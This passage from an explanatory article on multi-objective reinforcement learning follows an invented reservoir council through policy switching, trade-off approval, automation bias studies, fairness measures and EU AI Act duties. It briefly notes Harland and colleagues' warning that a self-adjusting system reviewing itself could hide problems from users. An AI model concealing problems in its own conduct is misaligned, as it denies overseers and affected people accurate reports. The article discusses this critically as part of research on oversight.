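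$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*; \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\mathbf{w}'} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a; \mathbf{w}')$$

The update for 0.7 can then use what the network learned about A under 0.3.

They prove that each round of such updates multiplies the largest error in the weighted values by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 rounds cut the error to less than a tenth of its original size. The proof assumes exact updates for every situation, action and weight, whereas a neural network trained on samples only approximates them. In the video game Super Mario Bros., with weights chosen at random, the method still achieved about twice the average utility of the older update.

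Both networks assume a weighted sum, so no setting of the weights will reliably produce C. The networks can also be unreliable near a boundary. The best policy for the reservoir jumps from B to A at 0.667, and a network may smooth over this jump and produce a policy in between. The engineers should test the network at the exact weights the council wants, since its scores at nearby weights may not apply.

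### Asking for a result instead of a weight

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) conditions the network on the result the decision maker wants. The network's inputs are the current situation, the desired total for each objective, and the number of steps left to reach those totals.

Training works backwards from what happened. After each practice run, the program knows the total reward $\mathbf{R}_t$ that followed each step $t$ and the number of steps $h_t$ that remained. It treats the action taken at that step as the correct answer to the question of how to get $\mathbf{R}_t$ in $h_t$ steps, and trains the network to give that answer by minimising

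$$-\log \pi\left(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, \mathbf{R}_t\right)$$

The program looks for better compromises by taking one of the best results so far, setting a slightly higher target for one objective, and trying to reach it.

As the policy runs, the program subtracts each reward from the request. Suppose the council asks for 3,000 million cubic metres of irrigation water and at most two floods in ten years. If the first year supplies 310 million and has no flood, the request for the remaining nine years becomes 2,690 million and at most two floods.

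This approach can reach policies like C. Reymond and colleagues tested it on a submarine problem whose ten best compromises form an inward-bending front, and it was the only one of three methods to find all ten. In Minecart, the largest gap between the true front and what each method found was 0.27 for their network, against 1.00 and 1.60 for the other two. On problems with up to four objectives, one competitor matched or beat their network on this measure, but it did significantly worse with five to nine objectives.

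*Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) applies the approach to epidemic control. Wan and colleagues had earlier demonstrated a method on data from China, but it used linear weights and so missed any compromise where the front bends inward. A network conditioned on results needs no assumption about how a government weighs its objectives.

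However, a decision maker can ask for an impossible result. If the council requests 90% on both objectives, the network has no example to follow and may do worse than an existing policy. Reymond and colleagues rely on the network to generalise only slightly beyond the results in its training data, so the council should choose from results the network has already reached.

The training data can also mislead because they record single runs, whose results depend partly on chance. A reckless release schedule that caused no floods during ten dry winters would count as an example of how to avoid floods. The engineers can check for this by running the same request many times and reporting the average and spread of the results.

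### Generalised policy improvement

An agent can also combine stored policies one decision at a time. André Barreto and colleagues introduced this method, *generalised policy improvement*, in 2017 as part of their work on successor features. Hayes and colleagues describe successor features as a special case of learning with several objectives and linear weights.

For every stored policy $\pi_i$, the engineers need an estimate of what would follow each action if the system then used $\pi_i$ from the next step on. In each situation, the new policy takes the action with the best such future under the new weights:

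$$\pi_{\text{new}}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, \max_{i}\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Suppose the engineers have stored only policies A and D but may also use policies that are not in the table. The council gives both objectives equal weight, and the lake is three-quarters full in March.

| Action now, then policy (invented) | Expected irrigation (%) | Expected flood-free years (%) | Weighted sum |
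|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the gates, then A | 96 | 58 | 77 |
| Open the gates, then A | 90 | 72 | **81** |
| Shut the gates, then D | 64 | 90 | 77 |
| Open the gates, then D | 60 | 96 | 78 |

Policy A, trained for a high weight on irrigation, would shut the gates and score 77. Policy D would open them and score 78. The new policy opens the gates because opening them and then following A would score 81. It compares the options in the same way at the next decision, so it may not follow A from there.

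Its expected score is nevertheless at least 81. In general,

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_i\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

The reason is that using the new rule for one decision and then returning to the best stored policy cannot be worse than using a stored policy throughout. Keeping a stored policy is one of the options the rule compares. The same argument applies to every later decision.

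The guarantee depends on accurate estimates. If each weighted estimate can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the new policy can fall short of the best stored one by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With an error of half a point and $\gamma = 0.99$, the possible shortfall is 100 points, which makes the guarantee useless for a reservoir scored from 0 to 100. Actual losses may be much smaller, but confirming this requires testing.

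The guarantee also applies only to the weighted sum, not to each objective. At equal weights, a new policy with 65% irrigation and 100% flood-free years would score the same as B, which has 85% and 80%. Someone who relied on the guarantee alone could miss the 20-point loss in irrigation. Because the combined policy was not in the table, the engineers have to run it in the simulator to learn its separate scores.

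### Changing the parameters directly

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Averaging the parameters of A and B might seem an easy way to get a policy halfway between them, but it can fail completely. Consider a tiny network with two internal units:

$$f(x) = v_1 \max(0, u_1 x) + v_2 \max(0, u_2 x)$$

Setting $u = (1, -1)$ and $v = (2, 3)$ gives the same function as $u = (-1, 1)$ and $v = (3, 2)$, since the two units have only changed places. But averaging the two settings gives $u = (0, 0)$, so the output is always zero. Separately trained networks can differ in this way even when they behave alike.

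Xia, Wang and Herrmann (2025), in *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by staying close to one network. They train a policy with parameters $\theta$ for one set of weights, then retrain it briefly for slightly different weights to get $\theta'$. The difference between the two gives a direction, and they move along it in steps of varying size $\alpha$:

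$$\theta_\alpha = \theta + \alpha\,(\theta' - \theta)$$

If the first policy used a weight of 0.5 and the second 0.55, a step of $\alpha = 3$ gives a candidate policy for a weight of 0.65 without further training. The researchers test all the candidates, keep those that no other dominates, and usually then train each one briefly.

They call this a locally linear method because it treats a small region of parameters as if it were flat. Under certain smoothness assumptions, they prove that the error stays bounded for suitable step sizes, although it grows with the square of the distance moved. The method would not help with the invented reservoir, which has only a few separate policies and none in between. The method needs one fewer direction than there are objectives, and it tries every combination of steps along those directions. With 20 step sizes, each starting policy therefore produces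 20 candidates for two objectives, 400 for three and 8,000 for four.

Xia and colleagues compared their method with recent versions of the other approaches. Q-Pensieve (2023) makes preference-conditioned learning more efficient by reusing earlier versions of the network. GPI-LS (2023) uses generalised policy improvement, and MORL/D trains a population of separate policies that share information. The table gives results for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. Expected utility is the average score that a user with randomly chosen weights would get from the best policy in each set.

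| Method | Hypervolume, two objectives (hundred thousands) | Expected utility, two objectives | Expected utility, three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPI-LS | 1.15 | 226 | 163 |
| Q-Pensieve | 1.62 | 276 | 249 |
| MORL/D | 3.75 | 498 | **382** |
| Locally linear, no final training | 4.76 | 567 | 358 |
| Locally linear, with final training | **4.87** | **574** | 369 |

With two objectives, the locally linear method reached 98% of its final hypervolume before the last round of training, so most of the improvement came from moving through the parameters. With three objectives, MORL/D had slightly higher expected utility on Hopper and the four-legged robot Ant, though by less than the variation between runs, so the paper's results do not support its claim of a significant advantage for the locally linear method.

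The poor results for GPI-LS also call for caution, because the researchers used common settings and did not tune any method for a particular task. GPI-LS might do better with other settings, although nearly seven times as much training on two-objective Hopper raised its hypervolume only from 1.06 to 1.15. The experiments also measured the quality of each set of policies, not how well a system coped when a user's preference changed. Xia and colleagues say that selecting a policy was not their main concern.

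### Steering language models

Language models can face similar conflicts. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot whose replies have to balance humour, helpfulness and harmlessness.

One way to adjust the balance is to combine parameters. In a method from 2023 called *rewarded soups*, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the same language model for each reward and then average the copies:

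$$\theta_{\lambda} = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i$$

The factors $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Starting from the same model helps keep the internal units in corresponding places, so averaging is less likely to fail as it did in the tiny network. To make the chatbot funnier, the operator raises the factor for humour and recalculates the average. In 2025, Chen and Kwok developed a version that takes the user's preference into account when merging models. However, $\lambda_i$ is a share of the parameters, not a weight on the reward, so a factor of 0.5 for humour may not give the best policy for a humour reward weight of 0.5.

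The other way is to condition the model on the rewards. Engineers score many responses, write the scores next to them in the training data, and later put the scores they want in the prompt. This resembles a Pareto Conditioned Network and has the same weakness, since a user can ask for a combination of scores that the model has never achieved. Neither method has a guarantee like the one for generalised policy improvement, so developers have to measure the replies at each setting they intend to offer.

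### When retraining is unnecessary

A new preference calls for no retraining if five conditions hold:

- It concerns the same objectives as before.
- The environment still behaves as it did in training.
- The preference belongs to the family that the stored set or network covers.
- The stored scores are accurate.
- The system can afford to switch from its present state.

Hayes and colleagues give an example in which the objectives change. A traffic controller treats pollution in part of a city as a single objective. People then see on a map that pollution is high around a school, so the objective has to be split in two, one for overall pollution and one for pollution in sensitive places such as schools and hospitals. Two stored policies with the same total pollution might produce very different levels near the school, but their value vectors would not show this difference.

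The engineers can start by rerunning the stored policies and recording pollution at the school. This takes no training, and one of the policies may be good enough. They should include policies that others dominated on the old objectives, because a policy like E in the reservoir table might be the best one for the school. If none is acceptable, they have to train again, since the original training didn't specifically reward protecting the school.

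In military purchasing, the environment can change along with the preferences. Hayes and colleagues list changes in government, national priorities, international relations, technology and types of military operation. A new government with different priorities may be able to choose another stored plan. But if a new weapon makes a type of tank easy to destroy, the protection scores are wrong for every stored plan that includes the tank. Hayes and colleagues suggest that governments could respond to new predictions by selecting from a set of plans computed in advance. This works only if the planners included those predictions when they computed the set.

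A preference can also be of a kind that the stored policies don't cover. If the engineers stored only A, B and D because they expected preferences to be weighted sums, a council with an 82% floor gets D instead of C, with no sign of the mistake in the lookup.

Wrong scores can make a switch pointless. At equal weights, the council expects to gain 5 points by replacing A with B. If B really keeps only 70% of years free of flooding, that gain disappears, but the council still pays the full cost of switching.

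Even accurate scores may not apply on the day of the switch, because a value vector averages over the starting conditions. Suppose A has filled the lake by the end of March to store water for the summer. D reaches its 95% partly by keeping the lake low, so switching to D then would mean releasing a lot of water in the first weeks or running a higher risk of flooding. The engineers should compare the policies from the lake's present level, using $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s)$, the scores expected from situation $s$, instead of the average $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. They might find that the council should wait until autumn to switch.

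The starting point matters even more in military purchasing. A truck may take a week to build and a submarine more than ten years. A government that changes plans after six years has an unfinished submarine, workers trained to build it and contracts it can't cancel for free. The stored plan it switches to may assume that nothing is under construction, so the best way to move from the half-completed plan to a new one may be a policy that nobody has trained. Hayes and colleagues conclude that a solution has to stay optimal across the objectives throughout the change.

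If a condition fails, the engineers can still use the closest stored policy as a starting point for training, as Natarajan and Tadepalli did.

### Adjusting in small steps

These methods all need someone to supply the new preference. Harland and colleagues propose a system that works it out from people's reactions. It learns a set of policies, starts with a default or a guess based on information about the user, and then repeatedly acts, observes the reaction and selects another policy if the current one seems wrong. The user reviews the policy in the version that Hayes and colleagues describe, but Harland's system does this itself, using signals such as facial expressions and tone of voice.

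As one possible way to interpret a reaction, Harland and colleagues suggest changing the preference for each objective $i$ by

$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\,\hat{\zeta}\left(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}\right) - \tau_i$$

where $\hat{\zeta}$ measures the reaction, $\alpha_i$ sets the size of the change and $\tau_i$ is a threshold. Suppose the reservoir runs on D, which scores 60 and 95, and the ideal levels are 80 and 90. With $\alpha_i = 0.1$, $\tau_i = 0.5$ and a displeased reaction of −1, the change is +1.5 for irrigation and −1 for flood-free years. The system should therefore move towards policies with more irrigation. As written, the formula also lowers both preferences by 0.5 when the reaction is neutral, so a working version would need to apply the threshold differently.

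The system could then look for the best policy under the new preference, or move along the Pareto front to the next policy in the right direction. From D, the next policy is C, then B, then A. Harland and colleagues expect small steps to seem more stable to users, but acknowledge that large changes would take longer. A council that wanted to move its reservoir from D to A would have to switch policies three times, and might pay for each switch. The steps may not seem small either, because neighbouring policies such as C and B can operate the gates very differently.

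The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Researchers have tested some of its parts, including preference-conditioned networks and Q-steering, which moves towards a target the user chooses. Yang and colleagues showed that their network could infer hidden weights from a few sample runs, but the network received a numerical reward after each action. A frown is much less informative, because it might mean that the user's priorities have changed, that the policy never suited them, or that they are having a bad day.

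Harland and colleagues recognise several of these limits. The system can correct itself only after it has done something the user dislikes, and people may change their own behaviour in response, so its adjustments always lag behind. A system that reviews itself could also hide problems, so they recommend explaining each change and, where necessary, making up for harm already done.

The proposal suits a household robot better than a dam. A robot that cleans too noisily gets a reaction within seconds and can quickly return to its old policy. The effects of a new dam policy may take years to appear, and the farmers and the families on the shore would react to it in opposite ways. A system that followed their reactions would have to decide which group's objections mattered more, and the council should make that decision.

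## What it takes for decision makers to accept a trade-off

The council's signature on policy B would not show that its members understood the trade-off. *Informed acceptance* means agreeing to a policy while accurately understanding what it gives up and what else was available.

Trust is different. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as behaviour, such as taking the system's advice. People sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust. They can also get good results by accepting everything an accurate system recommends, but Raees and Papangelis regard that as mere compliance. Satisfaction is also different, because a council could be delighted with B after two years without a flood and never have heard of C.

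### Four conditions and some hard cases

Informed acceptance plausibly requires that the decision maker knows what the policy gives up, has seen real alternatives, could recognise a better policy, and can revise the choice.

An official who receives B as the engineers' default and approves it unread has only complied, even if B is what the official would have chosen. Reading B's scores would not be enough either, because the official can only know what a policy gives up by knowing the alternatives. A offers 10 more points of irrigation than B, and D offers 15 more points of flood-free years.

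A second official studies all the policies, can say what would be lost under each one, and rejects B because they believe no harvest is worth flooding homes one year in five. This official understands B as well as anyone who accepts it, so the explanation has worked. The share of people who accept a recommendation is therefore a poor measure of an explanation, and engineers could raise that share by hiding D.

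The alternatives also have to be real, meaning that the system can achieve them and a reasonable person might prefer them. A council that sees only B and E will find B easy to accept, because B has 15 more points of irrigation and only 2 fewer points of flood-free years. The council does not have to be free to choose every alternative. If the law required 90% flood-free years, only D would qualify, but the council could still accept D knowingly if it understood that meeting the requirement meant giving up 14 points of irrigation compared with C.

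People who are given a list of alternatives may not consider them all. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave some radiologists an AI system's five most likely diagnoses in order. When the top one was wrong, the radiologists still gave it as their answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the reasoning was correct. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis without an explanation followed wrong ones 25% to 31% of the time. The AI made different mistakes in the two groups, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, if engineers put a recommended policy at the top of a list, the council may not weigh the rest.

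People can also recite the scores without being able to use them. In the robot study by Sukkerd and colleagues, participants who saw explanations still missed about a quarter of the plans that did not suit them. Including some bad options on purpose is one way to test whether people can use the scores. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions about their proposals, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The engineers could leave E in the table and see whether the council notices that C beats it on both scores. Someone who cannot decide between B and D has not failed this test, since the two may be equally good by that person's standards.

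A council can knowingly accept a trade-off it can never undo, such as flooding a valley to build a reservoir. But it must be able to refuse or postpone the decision; otherwise it is only complying. AI advice can make it harder to refuse or postpone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong. In one of the experiments, access to the advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by 11 when something was. The council's ballot should therefore include "none of these" and "not yet".

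### Do explanations improve judgement?

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 cases. Those who received step-by-step reasoning from an AI system were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

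Part of this gain may have come from better advice. The AI was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases where the AI was either right in every group or wrong in every group, the reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison is fairer, but it removes cases in which the AI's help made a larger difference.

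Other experiments found no improvement. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of that increase appeared to come from cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers planned the tests of accuracy and reliance in advance but not the comparison of right and wrong predictions, so the last finding is more tentative.

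In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and a council could easily mistake that confidence for understanding.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests one way this might happen. Participants valued the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that their attention moved from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging to the explanation. Council members might likewise read a paragraph about B instead of the table.

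Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. They judged that explanations and other attempts to help people do this had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five, and no effect or an unclear one in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the review provides little evidence about experienced officials.

Expertise and training don't prevent people from being misled by wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases and scored 14.0 points lower than the others (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the participants in each group chose to consult the AI, according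 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Augmentation or erosion* reviews an earlier mammogram study that found larger effects. When suggestions from a simulated AI system were wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system had been right in the first ten cases, which gave the radiologists a reason to believe it. Neither study tested explanations, but both show how much damage a bad recommendation can do if no explanation reveals the error.

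Warnings about particular cases seem more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw AI advice that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the AI's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For the reservoir, the engineers could flag any score that is based on only a few simulated years or changes a lot under a different rainfall model.

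Most of these experiments used questions with right answers, whereas the choice between B and D has none. The results therefore apply most directly to factual questions, such as whether B really keeps 80% of years free of flooding. They are also a reason for caution about preferences. If the council chose B because the explanation for it was fluent, the mistake would be harder to detect without a right answer to check against.

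### When the decision makers disagree

So far the council has acted as one person. Suppose instead that it has ten members with weighted-sum preferences. Six put a weight of 0.72 on irrigation and four put 0.1. The average weight is 0.47, which gives B the highest score, but B is no member's first choice. The six prefer A to B by 85.2 to 83.6, and the four prefer D, which they score at 91.5.

B may still be a good compromise. If a point means the same to everyone, choosing B over A leaves each of the six only 1.6 points worse off and each of the four 17 points better off. But a majority vote between A and B would select A. Reporting only the average weight hides both the disagreement and the decision to average instead of vote. An average weight also can't represent a member's insistence on 82% flood-free years.

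Members can also accept a decision without accepting its trade-off. A member who wanted D might agree that the council voted fairly and had the authority to choose B, but still think B floods too many homes. The farmers and families outside the council have accepted neither the decision nor the trade-off, however well informed the council was.

Average results can also hide disagreements about fairness. Suppose B could share its water among three equally large groups of farms in two ways. The first meets 100%, 100% and 55% of their demand. The second meets 80% of each group's demand, which is a lower average because it takes extra water to reach the remote farms.

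| Measure of welfare (invented example) | Unequal shares: 100, 100, 55 | Equal shares: 80, 80, 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | **85** | 80 |
| Geometric mean | **81.9** | 80 |
| Worst-off group | 55 | **80** |

These measures all belong to one family, the *generalised p-means*:

$$M_p(\mathbf{x}) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $x_i$ is the result for group $i$. Setting $p = 1$ gives the average, and lower values give more weight to groups that do badly. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -\infty$ only the worst-off group counts.

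Kim, Moondra and colleagues look for a small *portfolio* of policies that works for the whole family in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML, 2025). A portfolio has quality $\alpha$ if, for every $p$ up to 1, it contains a policy whose welfare is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible. In the farm example, equal shares reach 80/85, or 94%, of the best average, and a higher percentage of the best welfare for lower values of $p$. That option alone is enough for $\alpha = 0.9$, but $\alpha = 0.95$ requires both options.

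Their algorithm starts with the best policy for a very low $p$. It then works out how far $p$ can rise before that policy might no longer be good enough, adds the best policy for the new value, and repeats until it reaches 1. They prove that the number of policies grows no faster than

$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This limit doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders. It does depend heavily on $\alpha$, and is about ten times as high for 0.99 as for 0.9.

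One test used data from ARMMAN, an organisation in India that sends health messages to mothers and decides who should also get a call from a health worker. A single well-chosen policy achieved at least 92% of the best possible welfare across the values of $p$ tested, and two achieved 98%. Randomly chosen policies achieved 48% and 55%, respectively. The guarantee assumes the algorithm can find the best policy for each $p$, which is not always true in practice. In a simulated taxi problem, a portfolio designed for 90% reached only 87%. These experiments measured how well a few policies cover the family, but did not test whether people choose better from them.

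A portfolio covers only the disagreements that its family can represent. Suppose the engineers apply the method to policies A to E, with irrigation as the farmers' result and flood-free years as the households'. B is best for every $p$, so the council would see only B. The p-means treat the two groups identically, so they can't represent the view that homes matter more than crops, or a floor of 82%. The portfolio would cover every view in the family about how much inequality to accept, but leave out the options that matter to people who disagree about which group should come first.

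Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a different family, the Gini welfare functions, which sort the results from worst to best and give the largest weight to the worst. Their network learns fair policies for many such weights. They state that these policies always belong to the convex coverage set, but when the front bends inward, this is true only if lotteries (random choices between policies) are allowed. For example, three policies might give two groups (90, 10), (10, 90) and (45, 45). With a weight of 0.9 on the worse result and 0.1 on the better, the third policy scores 45 and the others 18, yet no ordinary weighted sum selects the third. An even lottery between the first two would average (50, 50) and beat it, but one group would get only 10 whichever policy was drawn.

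### When approval must be renewed

A preference-conditioned network can adopt a new policy as soon as an operator enters a different weight, and Mone and colleagues warn that small changes in weights can produce drastically different policies. Suppose the council approved the network at a weight of 0.5 on irrigation, where it behaves like B, and the operator later enters 0.66. B is still the best policy in the table at that weight, but the network shifts gradually from B to A, so it follows a policy that nobody has inspected, with 88% irrigation and 70% flood-free years.

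The council's old explanation was that A's 10 extra points of irrigation were not worth losing 20 points of flood-free years. That explanation does not justify the new policy, which gives up 10 points of flood-free years to gain only 3 points of irrigation. The new policy also has a lower weighted sum than B at the new weight (81.9 against 83.3).

The council should therefore approve particular policies and not the network as a whole. It could approve a short list of settings that the engineers have tested and let the operator switch between them. Approving a whole range of weights would be riskier, because it would include untested settings. The council should decide again in any of these cases:

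- The operator wants a setting that is not on the list.
- The engineers retrain or replace the network.
- Results fall outside the range that the council was told to expect.
- The reason for the choice no longer holds, for example because a legal minimum has changed.

A newly elected council can also reconsider the policy, but the old approval should stand until it does. Otherwise, the dam would have no approved policy after each election. Asking for approval after every minor change would be a mistake, because busy officials would start signing without reading.

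The self-adjusting system that Harland and colleagues propose switches policies based on people's reactions, so it would also need an approved list. They suggest using what the system learns from existing users to improve the starting policy for new ones. If several towns shared such a system, complaints in one town could change the starting policy in another, where nobody had agreed to the change.

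### What the record should contain

Someone who has to renew or challenge a decision needs to know what the council approved and why. The invented council's record might look like this:

| Entry | Invented record |
|---|---|
| Options | The council compared A, B, C and D. The engineers left out E because C beats it on both scores. |
| Scores | B meets 85% of irrigation demand and keeps 80% of years free of flooding. After 100 simulated years, the range for flooding is 72% to 88%. |
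| What B gives up | A has 10 more points of irrigation. C has 4 more points of flood-free years, and D has 15. |
| Reason | Seven members thought that C and D cost the farmers too much water. |
| Dissent | Three members wanted D because they put the safety of homes first. |
| Who bears the loss | Families on the shore face more floods than under D. The council will help pay for flood barriers. |
| What the approval covers | It covers one version of the controller, at one tested setting. |
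| Review | The council will review the choice in two years, or sooner after two floods in a row. |

The record should give the council's actual reason, not weights that someone worked out afterwards. Members should write their reasons in their own words, because a language model could write convincing reasons for an official who has not read the file. The record should also define the objectives, because a later council needs to know what each score measured.

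### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate provisions for the people who oversee a system and the people its decisions affect. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

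Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation to explain some decisions it bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

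The dam's controller could fall under Article 14 but not Article 86. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, and the controller might count as one. Article 86 excludes that part of the list, so the family on the shore could not use it to ask why the council chose B. But if the council used a high-risk AI system to decide which flooded families qualify for public assistance, a family it turned down could have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

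The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments which took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 14 is among the postponed duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so people may not be able to rely on it before December 2027 either.

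Neither article clearly requires anyone to show the council a set of policies. An operator could understand B's controller thoroughly and know how to switch it off, as Article 14 intends, even if the council chose B without knowing about C.

The council and the family also need different explanations, whatever the law requires. Before it chooses, the council needs to see the alternatives, their scores and how uncertain those scores are. The family needs to know afterwards what the council decided, what part the software played, why the council accepted more floods than it had to, and how to object.
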